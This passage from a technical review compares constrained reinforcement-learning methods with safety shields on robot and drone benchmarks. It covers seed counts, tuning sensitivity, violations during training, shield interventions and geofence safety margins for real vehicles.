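Sauté scored low because the experiments applied a discount factor of 0.99 per step to its budget, which loosened the limit. Its average cost in Goal at Level 1 was 94. Raising the factor to 0.999 cut the cost to 0.2 but also lowered the reward to −0.6, so neither setting gave a useful policy.

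### Learning from a camera

All these results come from agents that received sensor readings. *CRAX* repeats the Level 1 tests for plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS with 64 × 64 pixel images from two cameras, one on the robot and one viewing it from outside.

On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from either camera. This includes plain PPO, so the constraint alone cannot explain the failure. On the other three (Goal, Push and Circle), every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from sensor readings, and still less from the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the limit with cameras than with sensor readings.

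Each agent received a single frame at a time, which does not show how fast anything is moving, so some of the loss may come from missing information. The ranking in the table above is weak evidence of which method would do best on a drone that has to find cables with a camera.

### Aiming for no violations

In December 2025, Wagner and colleagues published SB-TRPO, a method for reaching zero cost. CPO handles a cost limit of zero badly because most of its training updates may ignore the reward.

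SB-TRPO estimates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fixed share β of it. If the best possible update would lower the average cost by 4 and β is 0.75, the update must lower it by at least 3. SB-TRPO uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. Setting β to 1 gives CPO.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version converges to the lowest possible cost. If β is below 1, it also converges to the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version uses estimated gradients and has weaker guarantees.

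The experiments compare SB-TRPO with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks: Circle with the Car robot, Push and Goal with both Point and Car, and speed limits for two other robots. All methods have a limit of zero and are run over 20 million steps and five seeds. "Safe reward" is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as 0. The table shows six of the methods on two of the tasks.

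| Method | Car Circle, safe reward | Car Circle, episodes without violation | Point Goal, safe reward | Point Goal, episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% |
| FOCOPS | 8.1 | 96% | 2.2 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 | 86% | 1.3 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 81% | 0.09 | 79% |
| P3O | 7.1 | 94% | −0.02 | 64% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% |

In Point Goal, CPO completed more episodes without a violation than SB-TRPO, but its reward was negative, which is worse than standing still. FOCOPS had the highest safe reward but violated the constraint in two out of three episodes.

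Wagner and colleagues compare safe rewards only among methods that complete at least half their episodes without a violation, which makes SB-TRPO the winner in Point Goal. FOCOPS would win if the cutoff were 30%, and TRPO-Lagrangian would win at 70% despite earning almost no reward.

SB-TRPO does not satisfy a hard constraint on this task either. Its average cost was 18, which would meet a limit of 25, but 32% of its episodes contained a violation, so those episodes had an average cost of about 56. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

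The zero limit puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage. Since no cost is below zero, the multiplier can never fall. If it starts low, it may permit violations for a long time, and if it starts high, it can make the agent permanently overcautious. With the limit raised to 15, the existing methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks they earned somewhat more, but were again clearly less safe.

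### Rewarding a margin below the limit

Hazra and colleagues took a different approach in September 2025. Their method, IP3O, combines P3O's penalty for exceeding the limit with a small bonus for staying below it. If x is the average cost minus the limit, the penalty in simplified form is

x when x ≥ 0, and α · (exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0,

multiplied by a fixed weight. A negative penalty acts as a bonus, and α sets the largest bonus possible. With α = 0.5, the bonus is 0.32 when the cost is half a unit below the limit, and almost 0.50 when it is 5 units below. Backing off further earns practically nothing more, so the agent has little reason to abandon its task for the sake of safety.

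Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with plain PPO and eight constrained methods, including CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and both Lagrangian versions of PPO. They used speed-limit tasks for four robots, the Goal and Button tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, and several tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, all with a limit of 25. IP3O had the smallest violations overall on the speed and Bullet tasks, and was slightly behind the best method on Goal and Button. For two of the running robots, FOCOPS earned more reward but exceeded the limit.

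IP3O's results depend on its weight α, which was 0.5 for the speed tasks, 0.1 for Goal and Button, and 1.0 for the Bullet tasks. When Hazra and colleagues lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two speed tasks, reward rose but violations became frequent, so α still trades reward for safety. The comparison favours IP3O unless the competing methods were given the same tuning for each suite.

### When a cost of 25.1 loses

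In Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS earned a higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3), but PPO-Lagrangian won the task because its average cost of 24.9 was within the limit and FOCOPS's 25.1 was above it. Such small differences in cost are common because most of the methods push the cost towards the limit, so many final policies end up just above or below it.

A gap of 0.2 in average cost is too small for these measurements to resolve. If the cost of individual episodes had a standard deviation of 25, an average over ten seeds with 128 episodes each would have a standard error of about 0.7, even if the seeds did not differ.

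Rescoring the same policies with a limit of 27 shows how much the results depend on the cutoff. The new scores are calculated from the average rewards and costs in *CRAX*. Scores for the three methods missing from the table do not change.

| Method | Wins at 25 | Wins at 27 | Safe at 25 | Safe at 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 7 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 5 | 58% | 88% |
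| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 96% | 100% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 1 | 79% | 100% |

P3O's lead shrinks to one win, and CRPO moves from a distant third to nearly level with FOCOPS. PPO-Lagrangian no longer stands out for safety.

Training with a different limit may also change how agents behave. *CRAX* tests PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. If other methods lose reward at different rates, the ranking at 15 may differ from the ranking at 25.

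### How many training runs are enough?

Two runs of the same method can end with very different policies because of chance events early in training. To measure this, *CRAX* trains every method with 20 seeds on the eight Level 1 tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended above and below the mean score by about 90% of that score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed the interval much less.

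Suppose two methods earn average rewards of 100 and 120 over five seeds, each with an interval of ±22%, or 78 to 122 and about 94 to 146. The uncertainty in the difference is about ±34, so a lead of 20 could easily be chance. With three seeds, as in the 2019 comparison, the same lead would be even weaker evidence.

Ten seeds are enough for some tasks but not others. In Goal and Circle, the half-width at ten seeds was only about 5%, but in Push, Lift and Pathway it was around 30%. P3O's win in Pathway at Level 1 is therefore very uncertain, because Sauté's reward was only 0.5% lower. P3O also won Height at Level 3 by less than 4%.

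A narrow interval can also mislead. In Reach and Push, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a researcher who stopped at three would have seen no sign of a problem.

### One setting that changes the order

More seeds would not correct for a poor choice of settings. The main comparison set PPO's clip parameter, ε, to 0.3, following earlier settings for robots without safety constraints. This parameter limits how much PPO's objective can improve from changing an action's probability in one round of updates. With ε = 0.3, raising a good action's probability more than 30% above its previous value does not improve the objective further.

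*CRAX* also tests ε = 0.1 on three Level 1 tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps. In Push, the change had a larger effect on reward than the choice of safety method:

| Method | Reward at ε = 0.3 | Reward at ε = 0.1 | Cost at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which has no clip parameter, earned a reward of 50.3 with its standard settings in the same test. The smaller ε also let PPO-Lagrangian and P3O nearly match or slightly overtake FOCOPS in Goal and Reach. Much of FOCOPS's apparent advantage on these tasks may therefore come from a poor setting in its competitors. Tuning can also help FOCOPS, and changing one of its settings raised its reward in Push to 71.2 in a longer test.

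Three seeds are too few to rank the three tuned methods, but an increase from about 30 to about 81 is too large to dismiss as noise. Only PPO-Lagrangian of the three would be safe under the strict limit of 25. Safety was less sensitive to tuning, and the cost stayed near the limit in most tests for PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS.

The training schedule can also matter. Agents that spent a third of their steps on each level in turn did better at Level 3 in Pathway and Height, but not in Goal.

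### Violations before the final policy

The scores so far describe only the end of training. *CRAX* also reports the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training, for four methods at Level 1. P3O, the method with the most wins, had the largest excess on every task except Circle. In Velocity its average excess was more than 25, so its average cost was more than double the limit.

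An episode of Velocity lasts at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million training steps contain at least 250,000 episodes. If each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, P3O was speeding for over six million more training steps than the cost limit allowed. Its final policy still counted as safe, with an average cost of 19.3.

PID-Lagrangian exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded it, as expected from its damped multiplier. Their final scores do not show this difference. P3O learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks, but its early violations could rule it out for a robot that learns while it operates.

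### Why simulation speed matters

Researchers often use few seeds and default settings because training is slow. Safety-Gymnasium runs physics on ordinary processors, while *CRAX* runs thousands of copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task. *CRAX* reached about 340,000 with a humanoid and about a million on two other tasks. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies were running.

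At 20,000 steps per second, 500 million steps take about seven hours. With *CRAX*, a full PPO training run in Reach took 13 minutes. The whole comparison took two weeks on one GPU and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

To check whether its faster simulator leads to results similar to Safety-Gymnasium's, *CRAX* compares PPO-Lagrangian in both on a speed task for a four-legged robot, with ten seeds. In both, the reward levelled off near 3,000 and the cost settled around the limit of 25, though training in Safety-Gymnasium took nearly twice as many steps to get there. The two versions differed in their training code as well as their physics, and the check covers only one task, which has no obstacles.

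The speed also makes it practical to rank the methods after tuning. Testing three clip values for PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and P3O on all 24 tasks, with ten seeds each, would take 2,160 training runs. At 13 minutes per run, they would take about 20 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 630 days at seven hours per run.

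## What happens when shields and constrained learning run on the same tasks?

Shielded agents usually violate the constraint less often than constrained learners on the same task. In some experiments they also reach the goal less often, and most shielded agents start with knowledge that the constrained learners lack. A low violation count alone therefore does not make a shield the better choice.

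Early experiments are little help in choosing between shields and constrained learning. In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues ranked shields only against one another in their pendulum and quadrotor tests. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues counted violations only for the methods without a shield. More recent experiments measure violations and returns for both shields and constrained learning.

### Three shields and two constrained learners on ten tasks

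Goodall and Belardinelli compared their Gaussian-process shield with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, standard model predictive shielding and the dynamic version by Banerjee and colleagues. They trained each method five times on each task. The table gives the average return at the end of training. The percentages are the share of episodes without a violation, which was 100% for all three shields on every task.

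| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Predictive shield | Dynamic shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Pole, moving cart | 31 | 43 | 65 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91 | 85 | 81 | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
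| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90%) | 33.4 (15%) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Road in 2D | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (97%) | 24.1 (7%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The paper reports that the Gaussian-process shield had the highest return of any violation-free method on seven tasks. Two of the seven are ties, and on four others its lead over the next violation-free method is smaller than the standard errors. On the remaining task, Road, the lead is clear but only about 1%.

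The layouts explain much of the pattern in the obstacle tasks. In Obstacle 1, the agent starts at (0, 0) and has to get past x = 3. The obstacle covers x from 0 to 1 and y from 2 to 3, well away from the direct route, so both constrained learners completed every episode without a violation. In Obstacle 2, the goal starts at (3, 3) and the obstacle covers 1 to 2 in both coordinates, so the direct route runs through the middle of the obstacle, and PPO-Lagrangian had a violation in every episode.

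A policy that avoided the obstacle could have matched PPO-Lagrangian's higher return. The reward is 30 for reaching the goal plus the distance gained towards it, so any route that arrives in time earns 30 + √18, or about 34.2. A detour past a corner of the obstacle is only about 5% longer than the straight line and fits easily into the 200 steps. The Gaussian-process shield's average of 22.9 means that some of its episodes ended short of the goal.

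Obstacle 3 combines a long obstacle with a boundary, so it is the closest of the ten tasks to a flight with both an obstacle and a geofence. No method did well on it. PPO-Lagrangian reached the goal but kept only 15% of its episodes free of violations, and the shields prevented every violation but mostly missed the goal. (CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have exactly the same returns and error margins in Obstacle 4, which has a different layout. One of the two rows may be a copying error.)

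Constrained learning most clearly outscored shielding on the second pole task, where the agent is rewarded for moving the cart. CPO had a return of 152 with violations in 2% of episodes, while the Gaussian-process shield had a return of 31 with none. The maximum return per episode is 200, so CPO's unsafe episodes added at most 4 points to its average, which would still have been at least 148 if those episodes had counted as zero.

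The shield is proven to keep at least 98% of episodes on this task safe, and CPO's measured safety record is as good as that guarantee. The same is true on five of the ten tasks. But CPO has no comparable proof, and another training run could be worse. The stated guarantee also needs correcting, because a bound of 98% over 200 steps corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, whereas the caption of the results table gives 1 in 100,000.

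The cost limit in these experiments was 0.01, which without discounting allows a violation in at most 1% of episodes. On four tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation in every episode, so its average cost was at least 100 times the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constrained learners' violations to the fact that these methods limit cost only in expectation, but that does not explain these worst results, because PPO-Lagrangian failed to meet even the limit on expected cost. We can therefore infer little from these results about how safe a policy that met the limit would have been.

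In the Road task, the constraint is a speed limit, and reaching the goal earns 23 points at any speed. PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in every episode, but speeding did not raise its reported return. Training still favored speeding, because the discounted return is higher when the agent arrives earlier.

### Pedestrians and a military zone

Ascari and colleagues isolate the shield's effect more cleanly in their LogiCity experiments. Their option-based agents all use the same PPO settings and choose among the same four routines, each of which drives to the next crossing in one direction. One agent has no safety mechanism, one loses points for violations, and one has a Lagrange multiplier. Two more have the option shield, one with a critic trained beforehand and one with a critic that learns during training. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds.

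On the Large Map, the agent with a shield whose critic learned during training committed 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent and 87% fewer than the unprotected one. With a pretrained critic, the shielded agent's violations were close to zero. All of these agents learned to reach the goal. The agent that lost points for violations did not learn to reach it. Neither did two agents that chose single moves instead of options, one of which had a one-step shield.

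The Lagrangian agent was a well-tuned opponent. Ascari and colleagues tried 16 combinations of cost limit and multiplier step size on each map, with three seeds each, and chose the one with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. The results for the chosen limit of 0.05 on the Large Map show why further tuning would not have closed the gap:

| Multiplier step size | Return | Violations in training |
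|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 828 |
| 0.02 (chosen) | 0.60 | 773 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 339 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 211 |

A multiplier that updates faster reduces violations, but the agent stops reaching the goal. If the chosen agent's total over ten seeds was close to 773, then 83% fewer means the shielded agent had about 130. So the shielded agent learned the task with about as many violations as the agent with a fixed penalty, which had about 140 but never reached the goal and had a return of zero.

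These totals should be compared with care because agents complete different numbers of episodes. An agent that stands still for all 800 steps of each episode completes 625 episodes in a run, while one that reaches the goal after 100 steps completes 5,000. A total per run therefore makes an agent that stands still look better than it should. The totals are more useful for comparing the shielded and Lagrangian agents, since both learned to reach the goal.

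All agents learned to reach the goal on the Stochastic Map, where an agent repeats its last move with probability 0.3. The shield whose critic learned during training had 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent and 75% fewer than the one-step shield. With a pretrained critic, the reductions were 99% and 98%. The advantage over the one-step shield is consistent with the braking calculation for this map, because a rule that checks only the next cell leaves too little room to stop.

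### A shield without extra knowledge

The *PROSH* shield receives the same observations and costs as a constrained learner, and it is not given a model, rules or a backup controller. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks against CPO, FOCOPS, Sauté and two Lagrangian methods. They ran each method with three seeds. The cost limit was 5 per episode on the two Goal tasks and 10 on the other four.

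On the two speed-limit tasks, *PROSH* stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It earned more reward than CPO, FOCOPS and Sauté with Half Cheetah, a running robot. With the one-legged Hopper, Sauté was also safe and earned the most reward.

The two Circle tasks test a geofence. *PROSH* kept its cost below the limit after a short initial period with both the Point and the Car robot. CPO and FOCOPS earned about the same reward or very slightly more, but they exceeded the limit, as did both Lagrangian methods. Sauté was safe but earned less reward.

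The Goal tasks, with hazards to avoid, were harder. *PROSH* had an average cost below 5 on both, although with the Car robot the variation between runs extended above the limit. CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit, even late in training. Sauté kept its cost low by giving up almost all reward.

"Safe" here means that the average cost stays within the limit, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli count only episodes without any violation as safe. Readers therefore cannot rank the two shields by combining the results.

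The theory behind *PROSH* also gives little assurance at these settings. It allows the expected discounted cost to exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor for costs. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the possible excess is 400 times the error. To keep the excess below 1, the critic's error would have to be below 0.0025 in every state. The evidence that *PROSH* stays within the budget is therefore mainly experimental and comes from three seeds.

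The methods had the same information but were not tested under equal conditions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set *PROSH*'s learning rates separately for each task, over a hundredfold range for its main policy, while the competing methods used their software library's settings. Training typically lasted a million steps, a tenth of what Ray and colleagues had used for comparable methods on similar robots. Unlike *PROSH*, CPO and FOCOPS cannot make up for this by reusing stored experience. The two Lagrangian methods are fairer comparisons because they use the same underlying learning algorithm as *PROSH*, TD3.

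### Does a shield lower the best possible return?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that blocking actions with a sufficiently permissive shield, which the paper calls a safety filter, does not reduce final performance below that of the best safe policy.

The theorem starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent safe forever with certainty. Call this set Ω. A perfect filter turns each proposed action a in state s into an action φ(s, a) with two properties:

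- φ(s, a) always keeps the agent in Ω.
- If a would keep the agent in Ω anyway, then φ(s, a) = a.

The agent trains with the filter on, as though the filter were part of the environment. The filter makes every executed action safe, so no learned policy can earn more with it on than the best safe policy. The filter also never changes a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy still earns its full return. The highest return achievable with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy. If a learned policy is within ε of the best return with the filter on, the filtered policy is also within ε of the best safe return.

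The earlier problem of three routes past a forbidden zone illustrates permissiveness. A perfect filter blocks both routes through the zone, and the agent can still learn to earn 30 on the safe 20-step detour. If the filter also enforced a wide margin that lengthened the detour to 25 steps, the best return would fall to 25. The theorem does not guarantee the 42 points for flying straight across, because no safe policy earns them.

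The theorem applies only if training episodes start in Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities change over time. The learning algorithm must also be one that converges on ordinary tasks of this type, which is hard to guarantee for neural networks. The same filter must stay on after training. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes.

Randomness can make the theorem inapplicable. In the five-cell corridor, where every move can slip, Ω contains only the goal, so the theorem does not cover an agent that starts anywhere else.

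In experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered baselines. The lack of violations is consistent with the first property of a perfect filter but cannot confirm the second, because a filter that blocks many safe actions would also have no violations. Checking the second property directly requires knowing Ω, and the computation this takes with standard methods grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates.

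Higher returns than the baselines' do not establish that the theorem's conditions held, either. An unfiltered agent can choose any policy that a filtered agent can, plus the unsafe ones, so with perfect training it would earn at least as much. If it earned less, it had not found its best policy. The experiments do support the practical claim that a filter need not hurt performance and may make learning easier.

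Practical shields can be much more cautious than a perfect filter. In Obstacle 2, where the obstacle is 1 unit wide, the backup controller brakes in proportion to speed. By the published equations, it needs about 0.77 units to stop from top speed, while braking with full force would take about 0.3. The shield therefore blocks some fast approaches from which the agent could still stop in time. The theorem does not apply to such a shield, and this caution may explain some of the reward it lost.

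### What each method knew

Goodall and Belardinelli concede that their comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is "not directly fair", because their shield has a backup controller and an invariant set. They add that their comparison with the two predictive shields unfairly favors those shields. The predictive shields need an exact model without randomness, so they were run on tasks without disturbances or sensor noise. The three shield columns in the table therefore show results from slightly different tasks.

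The amount of extra knowledge the shield needs varies by task. In the obstacle and road tasks, the backup controller only has to brake, which requires no detailed model because a stationary vehicle will not hit a stationary wall. The pole task requires much more. The designer derived the backup controller from the equations of motion, then used the same equations and the bounds on disturbances to compute the invariant set. Although the shield learns its own model from data during training, the designer needed a model of the pole task before training could begin.

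A constrained learner could also use some of this knowledge. For example, it could start by imitating the backup controller instead of acting at random, or receive the distance to the obstacle as an extra input. Comparing shields with a learner that had this help would measure the benefit of checking actions separately from the benefit of prior knowledge.

In LogiCity, the shield has safety rules and can detect pedestrians and the military zone in the four neighbouring cells, which the policy cannot. Ascari and colleagues assume the rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free. The Lagrangian agent can learn where pedestrians stand only by running into them. The 83% reduction is evidence of what correct safety information can achieve. A test with faulty sensors would show how quickly the advantage shrinks.

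### Violations during training and after it

The safety scores in the ten-task comparison describe only the end of training, so they omit some violations that the Gaussian-process shield allowed early on, before its model was well calibrated. A full count would also include any violations in the buffer of random experience that training starts with. The LogiCity totals, by contrast, cover training but do not measure the final policy separately.

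Violations during training and violations afterward need separate figures because their relative importance depends on where training takes place. Suppose method A has 800 violations during training and later violates the constraint on 0.1% of flights, while method B has 100 during training and later violates it on 1% of flights. If both learn on a real drone, B has fewer total violations after 10,000 flights (200 against 810), but A has fewer after 100,000 (900 against 1,100). A combined total could therefore favor either method, depending on how many flights it covers. If both learn in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, A is better from the first real flight.

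In LogiCity, the pretrained critic had to learn from recorded moves before the agent's own training began. Collecting such data on a real vehicle could involve violations that the near-zero total for policy training would not include.

### Switching the shield off

An agent can stay safe with a shield on without having learned to act safely. Goodall and Belardinelli also ran their learned policy with the shield off after each update. At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations, but the policy was still unsafe without the shield.

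A shield that silently replaces unsafe actions does not discourage the agent from proposing them, so a policy that is optimal with a perfect shield can crash within seconds without it. The Gaussian-process method gives the agent some reason to avoid unsafe actions, because it trains the policy on simulated runs without the shield and gives no further reward after a violation. The resulting policy was still not safe without the shield.

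Testing a shielded policy with the shield off shows how much its safety depends on that one component. A sensor fault could disable a drone's shield, and an operator would want to know whether the policy usually stays inside the geofence without it or needs constant correction. Constrained learners are always tested this way because they have no shield.

The result should be reported alongside the score with the shield on, because an operator who will always fly with a shield needs to know how the policy and shield perform together. The policy's reliance on the shield may also be justified. For example, it could approach obstacles quickly because the shield will brake in time.

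### Interventions and computing time

All three shields scored 1,000 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns 1 point per step for staying upright and a bonus for moving forward. CPO scored 1,005 and had violations in 2% of episodes. Judged by returns alone, the Gaussian-process shield appears to have solved the task almost as well as CPO, and more safely.

The intervention count changes how this result should be read, because the Gaussian-process shield overrode the learned policy at every step. Its verified invariant set was so small that the shield classified almost every state as unrecoverable. The backup controller kept the robot upright for the full 1,000 steps and would have earned the same score without any learning. Goodall and Belardinelli report the overrides and conclude that the usefulness of their shield depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size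 of the invariant set.

An intervention count may be low because the agent has learned to avoid danger or because the shield has failed to detect it. Researchers can tell these causes apart by looking at interventions and violations together, with the shield on and with it off.

Computing time can make a safe method impractical. On the pole task, the Gaussian-process shield took about 1.7 seconds to select an action with a recovery horizon of 20 steps, and 6.5 seconds with a horizon of 100. A drone that needs one command per second couldn't use the shield at either horizon without faster hardware or software. A constrained learner doesn't run a shield, so it needs only the time its neural network takes to choose an action.

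The shield was slow to calculate, but on the same task its policy reached the best possible performance in less than a tenth of the steps that CPO or PPO-Lagrangian needed. The slow calculation may be worthwhile when each step adds wear to a physical machine. In a fast simulator, the constrained learners could take the extra steps and still finish sooner.

The option shield takes much less computing time. On the Large Map, every 100,000 steps took 156 seconds with a neural critic trained alongside the agent, compared with 115 seconds for the Lagrangian agent. On the Stochastic Map, the times were 193 and 112 seconds. With a pretrained critic, the option shield was slightly faster than the Lagrangian agent on both maps, not counting pretraining time. All of these runs used a laptop.

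### A table for a fair comparison

A fair experiment would run at least five agents on the same task: a plain learner, a constrained learner, a shielded learner, a constrained learner with a shield, and the backup controller alone. The fourth agent combines the two approaches because constrained learning could reduce the number of unsafe proposals and the shield could stop the rest. Running the backup controller alone shows how much of the score requires learning.

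All the learning agents should have the same sensors, disturbances, training steps and number of tuning runs. If the shield needs knowledge that a constrained learner cannot use, the report should say so and test the shield with that knowledge slightly wrong. For each agent, the researchers would then fill in the following entries, leaving out those that do not apply:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
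| Knowledge | Equations, rules, controllers, sensors and recordings supplied to the agent |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried and steps used to try them |
| Violations before training | Violations in random starting data and in pretraining |
| Violations during training | Number per 100 episodes and per 1,000 steps |
| Final violations, shield on | Share of episodes with any violation, and average cost |
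| Final violations, shield off | The same two figures for the learned policy alone |
| Success | Share of episodes that reach the goal in time without a violation |
| Return | Average over all episodes, including unsafe ones |
| Interventions | Share of steps on which the shield changed the action |
| Decision time | Longest time to choose an action, next to the time available |

Benchmarks should count fence crossings, collisions and missed deadlines separately. Otherwise, an agent that hovers at its starting point and one that flies through a building to arrive on time could both have one violation per flight.

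## Do the results carry over to real vehicles and robots?

All the comparisons so far took place in simulators. Tests on real machines are encouraging but small. Policies trained in simulation have steered real drones around obstacles, in one case at up to 7.5 m/s. A shield has also supervised a drone in a laboratory canyon. None of these studies measured how often a real vehicle crosses a geofence.

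### What a simulator leaves out

In most benchmark tasks, the simulator gives the agent exact readings, carries out each command immediately and applies the same equations of motion in every episode. On a real vehicle, the position estimate can be metres off, commands take effect after a delay, and wind or a weak battery changes how the vehicle responds. The vehicle also has to detect obstacles with sensors of limited range and field of view. Yu and Scheidegger list outdated maps and manipulated satellite signals as further causes of geofence violations, because even a controller that works correctly can then enforce the fence in the wrong place.

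Domain randomisation prepares a policy for some of these differences by varying the simulator during training. For their drone, Mestres and colleagues randomised thrust, drag and the delays in commands and feedback, and added disturbances to the velocity. A policy that works across the whole range should also work on a real drone that falls within it. A shield that uses a single model of the vehicle needs a safety margin instead.

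### How much smaller must the fence be?

Suppose a drone flies towards its fence at 10 m/s. Its position estimate can be wrong by 2 m, and 0.4 seconds pass between a measurement and the drone's response. The shield assumes that the drone can brake at 4 m/s², but a tailwind reduces this to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the errors add up:

| Source | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 2 m | 2.0 m |
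| Delay | 10 × 0.4 | 4.0 m |
| Weaker braking | 10²/(2 × 3) − 10²/(2 × 4) | 4.2 m |
| Total | | 10.2 m |

The shield must therefore enforce a fence 10.2 m inside the real one. The table omits the 12.5 m that the drone needs to stop under the shield's own model, because the shield already allows for it. On a square field 100 m on a side, the 10.2 m margin leaves 63% of the area usable. At 5 m/s, the margin falls to about 5 m and the usable area rises to 81%, because halving the speed halves the distance flown during the delay and cuts the braking error to a quarter.

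A fixed margin has to suit the worst case, so it is larger than necessary when the drone flies slowly or parallel to the fence. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) was an early attempt to learn a better rule. In its simulation, a six-rotor drone followed a planned route inside a box-shaped geofence, and random wind pushed it out on about a quarter of flights. The recovery controller switched off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the mission. A fixed rule triggered this controller whenever the drone came within a set distance of the fence. The learned rule also used the drone's velocity and the wind, so it could treat a drone flying along the fence differently from one heading straight at it.

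Ordinary random exploration failed because the parachute opens only once. An agent that opens it at random on 0.5% of steps will do so on over 99% of 1,000-step flights, leaving very few completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues therefore began training with flights recorded under the fixed rule. The learned rule then kept the aircraft inside more often for the same rate of parachute use. They tested it on one simple mission and did not fly a real aircraft.

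### Keeping a car inside a polygon

Yu and Scheidegger also worked only in simulation, using the driving simulator CARLA. Their controller predicts where the car will be a short time later if the current command continues. If the car will still be far enough inside the fence, the controller does nothing. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest change to the steering and braking that keeps enough distance, and if it finds none, it brakes fully. The prediction combines standard equations for a car's motion with corrections from a neural network.

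The main score combines how accurately the controller intervenes with how often it then keeps the car inside the boundary. A perfect score is 1. The best versions of the controller scored 0.935 on an electric Audi and 0.922 on a Lincoln. The best versions without a neural network scored 0.896 on the Audi and 0.905 on the Lincoln.

The Lincoln tests included 160 scenarios in which the car would have stayed inside without help and 98 in which it would have left. If each scenario counts once, the published scores correspond to these numbers:

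| Prediction | Unneeded interventions (of 160) | Fence crossings (of 98) | Median closest distance to the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and neural network | 8 | 4 | 0.36 m |
| Equations only | 14 | 3 | 1.00 m |

On this car, the neural network made the controller less intrusive but no safer. It also let the car come within 0.36 m of the fence in a typical run. The controller took the car's position from the simulator, but on a real road, a position error of half a metre could turn such a near miss into a crossing.

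### A shield in a narrow canyon

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) tested a shield on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. They flew it through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory, where air from the rotors reflects off the walls and disturbs the flight.

Before each action, the shield computes two sets of states. The forward reachable set contains every state the drone could enter within a fixed number of steps after the proposed action, given a range of possible disturbances. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the drone could return to its current state despite those disturbances. The shield allows the action if the forward set touches no obstacle and lies entirely inside the backward set. Otherwise, a simple linear controller takes over. As with model predictive shielding, the drone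 must start in a safe state.

A wider range of disturbances enlarges the forward set and shrinks the backward set, so the shield permits fewer actions. Hadjiloizou and colleagues compared a fixed worst-case range with one that a statistical model predicted from recent flight data, and made five flights with each. In the canyon, 25% of the learned controller's actions passed the shield's safety check with the fixed range, and 63% passed with the predicted one.

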